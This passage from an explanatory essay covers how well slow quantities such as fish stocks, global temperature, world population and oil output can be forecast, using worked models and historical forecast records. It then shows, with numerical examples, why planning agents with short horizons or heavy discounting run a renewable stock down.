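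Inertia also makes it harder to measure the effect of a change. If dry decades tend to persist, a well that is low in a simulation of a single decade may be low because of the drought, the extra pumping or both. Lorenz concluded that the easier it is to forecast a climate from its present state, the harder it is to forecast its response to a change in conditions, because the simulations have to run longer than the slow swings last.

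### An exact example

A simple fish population shows how an average can be predictable when the yearly numbers are not. The Ricker model describes species in which crowding reduces the number of young that survive. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) uses a version with random variation to study how far ahead ecologists can forecast. If N fish remain after this year's fishing, the number that remain after next year's is

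N' = (1 − h) × N × exp(r(1 − N/K)),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The fleet catches a fraction h of the fish each year, r sets how fast a small stock grows, and K is the number at which an unfished stock exactly replaces itself. Take r = 3 and K = 1,000. A very small unfished stock multiplies about twentyfold in a year, and a stock far above 1,000 crashes.

In a model with the settings that Hilker and Westerhoff (2007) use as their example of chaos in *Preventing Extinction and Outbreaks in Chaotic Populations*, an unfished stock that starts at 100 then goes to 1,488, 344, 2,462, 31, 562, 2,091 and 79. A stock that starts at 101 follows almost the same path for a decade, but by year 20 it has 592 fish, while the one that started at 100 has 135. Their average sizes over the first twenty years are still close, at 971 and 995.

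The long-run average follows from the equation in four steps:

1. Take logarithms of both sides. This gives ln N' = ln N + ln(1 − h) + r − rN/K.
2. The change in ln N in one year is therefore ln(1 − h) + r − rN/K.
3. Add up the changes over T years and divide by T. The logarithms of the years in between cancel, which leaves (ln N_end − ln N_start) ÷ T = ln(1 − h) + r − (r/K) × average N.
4. As long as the stock survives, it stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. The left side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the average approaches K × (1 + ln(1 − h)/r).

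With no fishing, ln(1 − h) is zero and the long-run average is exactly K, or 1,000 fish. Kojima and colleagues derived this case and showed that the error over a given period depends only on the first and last counts. With r = 3, the unfished stock moves between about 31 and 2,463, so its average over T years is never more than 1,463 ÷ T from 1,000, or at most 15 fish over a century. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, much faster than the 1/√T expected for independent values, because a year with many fish causes a crash.

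Fishing lowers the average by a predictable amount. The table also gives the average catch, which is h/(1 − h) times the number of fish left in the water.

| Share caught each year (h) | Average stock after fishing | Average yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 926 | 231 |
| 0.5 | 769 | 769 |
| 0.8 | 464 | 1,854 |
| 0.88 | 293 | 2,151 |
| 0.94 | 62 | 974 |
| above 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

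Extinction is certain if the fleet catches more than a fraction h = 1 − e^(−r) of the stock each year, which is about 0.95. Even when the stock is small and growing fastest, it multiplies by only e^3, or about 20, in a year, so catching more than 95% leaves fewer fish than the year before. At h = 0.96, the stock shrinks by at least a fifth every year. The catch is greatest when h is about 0.88, not far below the extinction limit.

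Liz and Hilker (2014), in *Harvesting and Dynamics in Some One-Dimensional Population Models*, warn that the average depends on when the fish are counted. If the manager counts them just before the fishing season, the average rises as the fleet takes a larger share, from 1,000 with no fishing to 1,538 at h = 0.5, and keeps rising until h reaches about 0.86. A manager who looked only at these counts might think that heavier fishing was good for the stock, but the extinction limit is h = 0.95 whenever the fish are counted.

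If conditions vary at random from year to year, the limit still holds with the average of r in place of r, as Hening (2019) proved in *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models*. A manager who averages the growth factors e^r instead will set the limit too high. Suppose r is 2 in half of the years and 4 in the other half, so its average is 3 and the true limit is still 95%. The growth factors are about 7 and 55, with an average of 31. A manager using that average would conclude that a 96% catch is safe, but the stock would die out.

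### Forecasts of the form "if we do this"

Each row of the fishing table gives a forecast for a particular share caught by the fleet, without predicting what that share will be. Lorenz similarly noted that scientists can study what a doubling of carbon dioxide would do to the climate without predicting that it will happen.

An agent choosing an action needs only a forecast of what would follow from each option. It doesn't have to predict which option it will choose, and often it doesn't have to predict much else. Suppose the pump agent compares pumping 80 cubic metres a day with pumping 50. After 60 days, the second plan leaves 1,800 cubic metres more in the well, as long as the well neither runs dry nor overflows and the pumping doesn't change the inflow. Rain adds the same amount under both plans, so an error in the rain forecast doesn't change the difference between them.

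A forecast can also be useful without being precise. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, suggests testing a forecast by whether it can change a decision. He tells of a builder who laid 3,000 square yards of concrete after a forecast of five degrees overnight, and lost it all to frost. If waiting costs C and a ruined job costs L, the builder should lay the concrete only when the chance of frost is below C/L. If waiting costs €500 and a ruined job costs €10,000, the limit is 5%. A forecast of a 10% chance of frost is vague, but enough to make the builder wait.

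The same reasoning applies to the well. If pumping less costs the farmer €2,000 and would prevent a €50,000 loss, it is worth doing when the chance of that loss is above 4%. A rough forecast of the water level can be enough to decide this long before anyone can predict the day the well will run dry.

### When coarse forecasts fail

**Small events can decide the outcome near a threshold.** Hilker and Westerhoff simulated the unfished stock for 10,000 years and found that it fell below 50 fish in 8.7% of them, about once every eleven or twelve years. The average of 1,000 does not show this. If a real population could not recover from fewer than 50 fish, forecasters could predict long in advance that it would eventually die out, but the date would depend on details that nobody can forecast far ahead.

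A short-range forecast works better here because each crash came immediately after a peak of about 2,270 to 2,460 fish. When the simulated managers removed 250 fish in every such year, there were no crashes in 10,000 years.

Some systems have more than one possible long-run state under the same outside conditions. Lorenz called them intransitive, and thought that chance might determine which state prevails. In these systems, knowing the outside conditions is not enough to forecast even the averages. In 1975 nobody knew whether the Earth's climate was intransitive.

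**The driving conditions can change.** If warmer water reduced r from 3 to 2, the extinction limit would fall from 95% to 86%. A fleet that took 88%, the share that used to give the largest steady catch, would then wipe out the stock. Brayshaw warns that models built from past records can be poor guides when conditions change, because the records may contain nothing like the future state. Lorenz notes that all standard weather measurements date from a warm period between ice ages, so a rule that fits them may fail in an ice age. Similarly, a world model that an agent learns from experience may forecast well for the amounts of pumping or fishing that the agent has seen, but badly for an amount that nobody has tried.

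**People can react to the forecast.** Palmer notes that the future level of carbon dioxide depends on which nations sign climate agreements, and leaves this uncertainty out of his analysis. Neighbours who learn that their shared well is emptying may pump less, so that it lasts longer than forecast, or pump faster to get their share, so that it runs dry sooner. The pump agent can fix its own pumping in a conditional forecast, but not theirs. Bookkeeping and inertia are little help in predicting what the neighbours will decide.

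**The model can omit a feedback.** Liz and Hilker studied a version of the Ricker model in which fish have trouble finding mates when there are few of them. In the plain model, fishing always reduces the average number of fish left, so a manager who wanted to protect the stock would ban fishing. With the mating problem included and r = 4, an unfished stock grows so large that it crashes, has too few fish left to recover, and dies out from almost any starting size. Catching between about 9% and 91% of the fish each year gives the stock a chance of surviving.

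The plain model is also wrong about heavy fishing. At r = 4, its extinction limit is 98%, and the stock shrinks gradually towards zero as the catch approaches that limit. In the fuller model, the stock collapses suddenly at 91%, so a manager who raised the catch step by step would not see it shrink gradually first.

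## How accurate have long-range forecasts of slow quantities been?

Many long-range forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. Forecasts of global temperature and world population have done well, as have some in world politics. Forecasts of shortages have a much worse record.

### Global temperature

For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for early papers that gave both a future temperature path and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. They added projections from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Their main comparison covers 17 projections from 1970 to 2001. They left out one from 2007 because the uncertainties were too large over the ten years available.

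"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared the warming in 17 projections with the measured warming from each projection's publication to 2017, or to its last year if that came sooner. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Of the others, four projected too much warming and three too little.

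A projection can fail this test because its model responds wrongly to a given amount of greenhouse gas, or because the scientists misjudged the future amount. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also measured how much each model warmed per unit of forcing. Forcing is a change in the planet's energy balance from an outside cause, such as added carbon dioxide, measured in watts per square metre. In effect, they divided the warming by the rise in human-caused forcing and multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a model warmed by half a degree while forcing rose by one unit, the result would be 1.85 degrees per doubling. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched the measurements.

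The second test is the relevant one for choosing actions, because a government comparing emission levels needs a forecast of what would happen at each level and doesn't need to predict which level it will choose.

The best-known case is the three warming projections that the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Hansen's team considered Scenario B the most plausible, but it projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because the team expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases once common in refrigerators). Adjusting for that difference leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

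The two tests can also disagree the other way round. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell matched later temperatures almost perfectly but failed the second test. RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), a blog post by a co-author of the study, explains that Mitchell's model was too sensitive to forcing, but the forcing he used was too low, so the two errors cancelled. A planner who used that model to compare emission plans would have overestimated the benefit of cutting emissions.

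Although 14 projections passed the second test and only 10 passed the first, the average skill score was 0.69 on both. Hausfather and colleagues set the score so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. Scientists are unsure how large the real forcing has been, which widens the margins of error on the second test and probably helped some projections pass it.

There is also little evidence about how accurate forecasts are for the actions that matter most, such as drastic emission cuts. Hansen's Scenario C assumed such cuts and roughly constant forcing after 2000. It failed both tests, although the same model passed the second in Scenarios A and B. According to Hausfather and colleagues, the ratio of warming to forcing is a poor measure when forcing levels off like this. Nobody made those cuts, so measurements cannot directly test the model's forecast of their effects.

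Newer measurements have not changed the general picture. A January 2026 update on RealClimate gives measured warming of 0.23 degrees per decade since 1984, compared with 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 in Scenarios A, B and C. Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* (2026) reports that the 2025 temperature was nearly identical to the central projection in the IPCC's sixth assessment, but that assessment dates from 2021, so this is only a short test of its projections.

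Scientists still dispute how much warming to expect. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reports on a new way of grading climate models that favours some models scientists had set aside for predicting too much warming. Under this method, existing policies would lead to 3.25 degrees of warming instead of 2.6. The difference matters a lot for how much to spend on preparing for warming, but it doesn't change which of two emission plans would produce more of it.

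Temperature is also easier to forecast than some other parts of the climate. RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons* notes that earlier generations of models had Arctic sea ice that was much too stable, and that later ones got its trend about right. Anyone relying on the earlier models would have foreseen the warming but underestimated the loss of sea ice, one of its main effects.

### Population

In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000, which was 3.6% more than the 6.06 billion it estimated for that year in 1998. *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000), by the US National Research Council, found that the UN's projections for 2000 made from 1958 onward were all too high, by an average of 2.8%. The least accurate, made in 1968, was 7% too high. The projections were too high mainly because birth rates in several countries fell faster than demographers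 expected.

Forecasts for single countries were much worse. Their average error was 4.8% five years ahead and 17% thirty years ahead, and for some countries it was over 50%. For projections of 5 to 15 years, the demographer Bulatao estimates that the error for countries is seven or eight times the error for the world.

Forecasts of world population are more accurate than forecasts for single countries, partly because errors for different countries cancel. Migration also adds no error to the world total, since a person who leaves one country arrives in another. For single countries, migration is very hard to forecast. Demographers correctly predicted whether a country would gain or lose people through migration in only 60% of cases.

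Population changes slowly because most people who will be alive in 20 years are alive now, and demographers can count them. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN forecast 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people over 80. For people aged roughly 15 to 64, errors in the major world regions stayed within 2%.

*The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts*, another chapter of the same National Research Council report, explains that uncertainty compounds very little for about 25 years because most of the women who will have children during that time have already been born. If a demographer overestimates the number of children per woman by 10%, forecast births are 10% too high for about a generation. Then the extra daughters, who exist only in the forecast, start having children. Forecast births are now 21% too high (1.1 × 1.1), and a generation later they are 33%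 too high.

Although the errors compounded little, the average country error still grew by about 2.5 percentage points for every five years of forecast, in roughly equal steps, as errors do when they add up instead of multiplying.

The forecasters were less good at judging their own uncertainty. The UN publishes high and low projections around its central one. The real population of a world region fell between them less than 20% of the time at five years ahead, and 40% of the time at 20 years or more. For the world as a whole, the figure was 70%. A planner who weighted forecasts by their stated margins of error would have trusted the regional ones far too much.

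Forecasts beyond one generation disagree more. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with numbers still rising, but in 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s (Our World in Data, *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years*, 2023). It has since put the peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 (IMF, *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, 2025). *Terra Incognita* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) argues that global fertility has probably already fallen below the level that keeps population constant. Its model has population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (*新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026).

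The two peaks differ by only 13% in size but by 28 years in date. A forecaster can predict the size of a slow quantity fairly accurately and still be wrong by decades about when it will cross a threshold, because the quantity hardly changes from year to year near its peak.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

World politics has fewer physical or biological constraints than population or temperature, and many scholars think nobody can forecast it more than a few years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare, backed by a test, that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether each of 40 borders or states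 would change through secession, war or negotiation.

The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecaster's probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gave Pakistan a 90% chance in 1997 scored (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, because Pakistan tested weapons the next year. Someone who gave Japan 90% scored 0.81.

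For rare events, 0.25 is too easy a standard. A person who answered 0% to every nuclear question would have averaged 0.08. Tetlock and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasters with a rule that always forecast the actual share of cases in which a change happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: rule | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: rule |
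|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, experts' error averaged 0.034 and non-experts' 0.057. In 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country went on to declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, experts' error averaged 0.097 and non-experts' 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Error also grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast on border questions as on nuclear ones.

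Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasting nuclear proliferation rests on firmer science than forecasting secession. A country needs particular materials and equipment to build a bomb, and an expert can find out whether it has them. There is no comparable list of requirements for secession.

The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risks accumulate. A constant risk of 20% over five years implies 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods, although nuclear experts came closest to the right figures. An agent that made the same mistake would underestimate a slow harm even if it judged the near-term risk correctly.

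The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear and nine border specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. Their answer sheet had no option between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the nuclear result depends heavily on them, even though the statistical test treats 126 scores as separate observations. The researchers describe themselves as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

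In 1997 experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. Years of good scores on slow changes are therefore weak evidence of how well a forecaster judges a rare catastrophe.

### Shortages that did not arrive

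In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. The UN's population forecast from the same year was accurate. It projected 4.46 billion people in 1980, and the actual figure was 4.44 billion, according to Our World in Data. Ehrlich underestimated food production, which grew faster than population because of new crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation.

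In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and put $200 on each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them any rise in the metals' combined inflation-adjusted price over ten years, and they would pay him any fall. World population grew by about 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

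Unlike a stock, a price has little inertia, and no accounting identity ties next year's price to this year's. A price also depends on how people react to it. When copper is expensive, mining companies look for more, manufacturers use less or switch to aluminium, and scrap dealers recycle more. The wager is also weak evidence for Simon's optimism. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later reran it for ten-year periods from 1900 onward and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten.

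The forecast for American oil is harder to judge, because it was right for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that the United States, excluding Alaska, would produce 150 to 200 billion barrels in total, and concluded that output would peak between 1965 and 1970. Raising the assumed total by a third delayed the predicted peak by only five years. Output peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008.

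Then drilling companies combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid, and began to extract oil from shale. American output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and has since exceeded 13 million barrels a day. Hubbert's bookkeeping was sound, but it covered only the oil that companies could profitably extract, and new technology increased that amount. The limit on the well in the farm example is firmer, although a deeper borehole could extend it.

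Cape Town's water forecast missed in a different way. In early 2018 the South African city warned that low reservoirs would force it to shut off most household taps in April. It limited residents to 50 litres each a day, and the city's total water use fell to roughly half its level three years earlier. Farmers released some of their stored water. The city pushed the shutoff date back several times, the winter rains came, and the taps stayed on.

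The city had forecast what would happen if people went on using water as before, and they did not, so this was a heeded warning rather than a failed forecast. For an agent choosing how much to pump, such a forecast succeeds if the harm is avoided. For a researcher it is hard to assess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Ehrlich's famine forecast cannot be defended in the same way, because the famine failed to arrive largely as a result of farming improvements already under way when his book appeared.

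### Which forecasts people remember

Climate and population are the usual examples of slow quantities that people can forecast, partly because those forecasts worked. Choosing examples this way can make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Suppose that forecasters project 100 slow quantities and 30 turn out as expected. If later writers mention 24 of the successes and only 14 of the 70 failures, a reader will see a success rate of 63% (24 of 38) when the real rate is 30%.

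People can also remember failed forecasts more readily than successful ones. Ehrlich's prediction of famine is famous because it was so wrong, and people retell it as a lesson against all predictions of scarcity. Dull forecasts that were moderately wrong are the most likely to be forgotten.

The studies differ in how far they guard against choosing favorable cases. Hausfather and colleagues used fixed criteria to pick climate papers, and their set includes a 1971 projection that failed both of their tests. But they studied global temperature, in part because it has one of the longest and most accurate records. Climate models have had trouble with sea ice, so the result does not carry over to every slow part of the climate. The National Research Council's list of population projections for the year 2000 starts in 1958, so it omits most of the 1950s, when projections were often more than 10%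 out, according to Our World in Data. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose questions that gave long-range forecasters a fair chance.

An agent cannot assume that a quantity is predictable just because it moves slowly. American oil output declined slowly for almost 40 years before it began to rise. The successful forecasters knew most of what drove the quantity, such as how many people had already been born. Most failures came from factors that people could change, such as harvests, prices or drilling methods.

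Ideally, Tetlock and colleagues would draw their questions at random from all those that matter, but they admit that nobody knows how to list them. They propose instead that sceptics and optimists each nominate tough but fair questions for the other side. An agent's designers have an easier task, because they can list the stocks the agent draws on, have it forecast all of them, and keep the inaccurate forecasts along with the accurate ones.

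## Why does a short-horizon agent use up a stock even when it can see the end coming?

An agent with a perfect model will still run down a stock if its objective leaves out what happens after a few steps.

Suppose a stock starts at 100. At each step the agent can take up to 10, and whatever it leaves then grows by 5%, though never above 100. The agent predicts these changes exactly. At every step it makes a new plan to take as much as possible in total over the next five steps. It gives no value to any stock left after that.

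### Nine steps at the full rate

The planner can take at most 50 in five steps, and a stock of 100 can supply that. It therefore takes 10 at each step for as long as the stock can supply 50 over the next five.

| Step | Stock at the start of the step | Taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 88.7 | 10 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 10 |
| 7 | 62.6 | 10 |
| 8 | 55.2 | 10 |
| 9 | 47.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 39.4 | 3.9 |
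| 11 and after | 37.2 | 1.77 |

Taking 10 in each of five steps requires a starting stock of at least 45.5, but by the tenth step only 39.4 remains. Because the remaining stock grows by 5% per step, the planner now gets the largest total by taking little at first and 10 in each of the next four steps, so it takes 3.9. At the next step its window has moved forward by one, so it postpones the large takes again and takes 1.77, as it does in every later step. From the tenth step on, each of its plans ends with an empty stock, but it carries out only the first step of each.

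Taking 4.76 a step would have kept the stock at 100, because the remaining 95.24 grows back to 100. The five-step planner is ahead in total for the first 25 steps, but the steady plan overtakes it at step 26, by 123.8 to 122.3. After 100 steps, the steady plan has taken 476 and the five-step planner 253, and the steady plan still has its whole stock.

The length of the planning window determines how much of the stock survives. An agent that counts only the current step takes 10 whenever it can and empties the stock in the 14th step. With a ten-step window, the stock settles at 74.6 and yields 3.55 a step. With a 15-step window, the stock stays at 100.

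Until the tenth step, the planner's experience gives it no reason to change its method, because every plan it makes in the first five steps works out as expected. The economist Daniel Spiro (2014) argues in *Resource Prices and Planning Horizons* that owners of oil and minerals may have been in this position for most of the 20th century. If owners plan a fixed number of years ahead and could not profitably sell their whole stock in that time, scarcity plays no part in their decisions. They extract according to demand and operating costs until the remaining stock is small enough to limit what they can sell within the planning period, and then the price jumps.

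Spiro fitted this model to the oil market with a window of about 40 years. The model reproduced the slow fall in the real price after the Second World War and the sharp rise after 1998, while a model with an infinite horizon predicted the price rise about 40 years too early. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the owners' plans. The model also did not reproduce the price shocks of the 1970s. The oil price roughly halved within a year of the paper's publication as American shale output grew, which makes it less likely that scarcity explains the rise after 1998.

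Spiro cites earlier work in which rolling plans came close to the best possible result in models of saving and investment.

### A threshold inside the window

Now suppose that a stock which starts any step below 50 stops regrowing for good. The planner's model includes this rule.

From the fifth step, the planner's window includes the crossing. It correctly forecasts a stock of 47.5 at the start of the ninth step, and takes 10 anyway. As late as the eighth step, when the stock is 55.2, it could still avoid the crossing by taking 7.6 instead of 10. With that 2.4-unit reduction, the ninth step would start at exactly 50, and the stock could then supply 2.38 a step forever.

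But the planner compares only the totals for steps 8 to 12, and the stock can supply 10 in each of those steps without regrowing. Crossing the threshold therefore gives a total of 50, the same as if there were no threshold. Taking 7.6 first gives at most 47.6. So the planner takes 10, and the stock is below 50 at the start of the ninth step. Waiting then gains nothing, and a planner that takes sooner when two plans tie will take 10 in each of the next four steps and the last 7.5 in the thirteenth.

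The fault is in the planner's objective. Four steps before the crossing, the planner had correctly predicted its date and consequences. A more accurate model would not have changed any of the planner's actions, because the lost regrowth lowers the total only after the planning window ends.

Control engineers know this problem well. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that when the horizon is too short, an action with a small initial penalty can look attractive even if it gets the system into difficulty later. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a planner with no condition on its final state may be too greedy and drive the system into a bad state.

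### How wrong the model could be

A real agent would not know that the growth rate is exactly 5%. To judge whether taking 10 a step can last, it only needs to know whether the rate is at least 11.1%, the growth needed to bring the 90 units left after the first take back to 100.

| True growth per step | Most the agent can take forever | Full takes of 10 before the stock runs short |
|---|---|---|
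| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 3% | 2.91 | 11 |
| 5% | 4.76 | 13 |
| 7% | 6.54 | 15 |
| 9% | 8.26 | 20 |
| 11.1% | 10 | no limit |

An agent that estimates growth at 5% could be wrong by a factor of two and still be right that taking 10 a step is too much. An error in measuring the stock would also have to be large to change that conclusion, because at 5% growth the stock would need to be 210, and able to stay that large, to supply 10 a step forever. The date when the stock runs short is much less certain. When growth is near 11%, a small error in estimating it moves that date a long way, just as small errors in fertility moved the forecast peak of world population by decades.

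An agent could be too unsure of its model to plan step 14 in detail and still have ample reason to take less than 10 now. So the usual justification for a short window, that the model is unreliable, doesn't apply here.

### Clark's rule

An agent that discounts the future can empty the stock even though it counts every future step. A unit taken now counts as 1. If the agent leaves the unit for one step, it grows to 1 + g units, where g is the growth rate, and each of those counts as γ, the discount factor. Leaving the unit is therefore worth γ(1 + g). If this is below 1, the agent prefers to take the unit now. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the agent takes as much as it can until nothing is left.

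The mathematician Colin Clark published the classic version of this result in 1973, in his work on whaling and fishing. According to Olson and Roy's (1996) summary in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, he showed that whether conserving a resource is profitable depends on its discounted marginal productivity, which is the growth from one more unit left in place, multiplied by the discount factor. Even an owner with no competitors and complete foresight may prefer to drive the resource to extinction.

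With 5% growth, the agent uses up the stock if its discount factor γ is below 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.952, and keeps it if γ is above that. At γ = 0.95, it values taking 10 a step until the stock is gone at 98.7 and taking 4.76 a step forever at 95.2, so it empties the stock in 14 steps. At γ = 0.96, it values the first plan at 104 and the second at 119, so it keeps the stock. The effective horizon at the threshold is 21 steps, and it is longer for stocks that grow more slowly.

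| Growth per step | Agent liquidates if γ is below | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 5 steps |
| 5% | 0.952 | 21 steps |
| 1% | 0.990 | 101 steps |
| 0.0134% (5% a year, in daily steps) | 0.99987 | about 7,480 steps |

An agent that decides once a day with γ = 0.999 has an effective horizon of 1,000 days, but it would still use up a stock that regrows by 5% a year. Designers who choose γ by habit, without considering the length of a step and the stock's growth rate, can easily set it too low for the agent to preserve the stock.

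The farm's well is a harder case because rain refills it at the same rate whether it is full or half empty. Leaving water in it brings no gain, so an agent with any γ below 1 prefers to pump now. The agent's only reason to hold back is the crop it would lose if the well ran dry, and at γ = 0.9 that €50,000 loss counted for €1.33.

Discounting can also lead an owner to partly deplete a stock. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, Strulik (2017) models a stock whose growth rate falls as it nears its natural limit, so the largest sustainable harvest comes at half that limit. If the owner's discount rate is half the stock's maximum growth rate, the owner holds the stock at a quarter of the limit and harvests 25% less than that maximum. If the discount rate exceeds the maximum growth rate, the owner's plan has no sustainable stock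 level.

### When an impatient owner spares the stock

Clark's rule assumes that the last unit is as cheap to take as the first. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, disputed this for fish scattered across an ocean, because boats take longer to find each fish as the stock shrinks. Suppose a unit sells for €1 and taking it costs €20 divided by the number of units left, or 20 cents at a stock of 100 and €1 at a stock of 20. Even a very impatient owner would have no reason to take the last 20, because none of them would bring a profit.

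Sinn also describes two cases in which this protection fails. Fish that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay cheap to catch down to the last one. If the species needs more than 20 to survive, stopping at 20 is too late. In the example with a threshold at 50, an owner with these costs would cross it long before rising costs made the owner stop.

A stock can also be worth something while it stands, for instance because a larger stock makes later harvests cheaper. Olson and Roy include this value in the comparison. If one more unit of stock brings a return in each step equal to a share w of the value of a harvested unit, then leaving a unit is worth γ(1 + g)(1 + w) times as much as taking it now. At γ = 0.9 and 5% growth, Clark's product is 0.945, so the agent liquidates the stock, but a w of about 5.8% raises the value of leaving a unit to 1. In one of their worked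 examples, one more unit of stock never adds more than 37% in growth, yet an owner with a discount rate of 45% (a γ of about 0.69) still conserves the stock if it starts large enough. At 47%, the owner conserves only medium-sized stocks and harvests both small and large ones to extinction.

The size of the stock matters in other models too. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper and colleagues (1979) assume that each extra unit taken in a step brings less benefit than the last. An owner with a discount rate above the growth rate then drives the stock to extinction only if the stock starts small. From a large enough stock, even an infinite discount rate need not lead to extinction. The running example is similar because the agent can never take more than 10. If the stock could grow to 210, its regrowth would cover the full 10, and an agent with γ = 0 would never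 deplete it. The stock is in danger when the agent can take more than regrows, so a stock that was safe from a small fleet may not be safe from a large one.

Even a patient owner does not always conserve. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, studied species that die out below a minimum population and grow very slowly just above it. Near that minimum, driving the species extinct is most profitable even if the discount rate is low, because the stock would take so long to recover.

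In a variant of the example, only the part of the stock above 50 regrows, at 5% a step, and the owner has γ = 0.98, an effective horizon of 50 steps. At a stock of 100, the owner can take 2.38 a step forever. This is worth 119 to it, while liquidating is worth 96, so it keeps the stock. At a stock of 51, it would have to take nothing for about 80 steps for the stock to return to 100. Waiting is then worth about 24 and liquidating about 49, so the same patient owner uses up the stock.

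A short-horizon agent can do damage that outlasts it. If it leaves a stock close to the minimum, a successor with a longer horizon may find that restoring the stock isn't worth the wait. Cropper makes this point about stocks that open competition has already run down.

### Discounting, deadlines and rolling windows

Designers can shorten a horizon with a discount factor, a fixed end date or a rolling window. An agent can deplete the same stock under all three, but at different times and to different degrees. The table shows how each affects the basic example, without the threshold.

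| How the designers shorten the horizon | What the agent takes | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, γ = 0.9 | 10 a step for 13 steps, then the last 2.6 | Empty after step 14 |
| Fixed end date, after step 20 | 4.76 a step for six steps, 6.06 in the seventh, then 10 a step | Empty after step 20 |
| Rolling window of five steps | 10 a step for nine steps, 3.9 in the tenth, then 1.77 a step | Settles at 37.2 |

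The agent with a fixed end date is the hardest to detect because for six steps it behaves exactly like an agent that will conserve the stock forever. Then it runs the stock down, using the last unit in the last step. Anyone who tested it only over the first six steps would conclude that it manages the stock well.

Water engineers have faced a version of this problem in managing real reservoirs. *Comparison Between Robust and Stochastic Optimisation for Long-term Reservoir Operations Under Uncertainty* (2018) describes planning rules meant to ensure two years of water supply at all times. If the engineers optimise over one fixed two-year period, only the first time step has two full years ahead of it, and the guarantee covers less time at each later step. They solved this by moving the period forward one step at a time and keeping only the first decision from each plan.

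In the reservoir, a rolling window solved the problem caused by a fixed end date. In the stock example, it keeps 37.2 units, which is better than nothing but far below 100. The results differ because the reservoir's operators required a two-year reserve in every plan, whereas the five-step planner set no minimum for the stock left at the end of its plan.

Even the 37.2 figure depends on the planner not discounting. The planner leaves units in place because they grow, and that growth is worth waiting for only if the discount factor γ is above 0.952. A five-step planner with γ = 0.9 would take 10 units a step until the stock was empty.

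### Plans that the agent keeps revising

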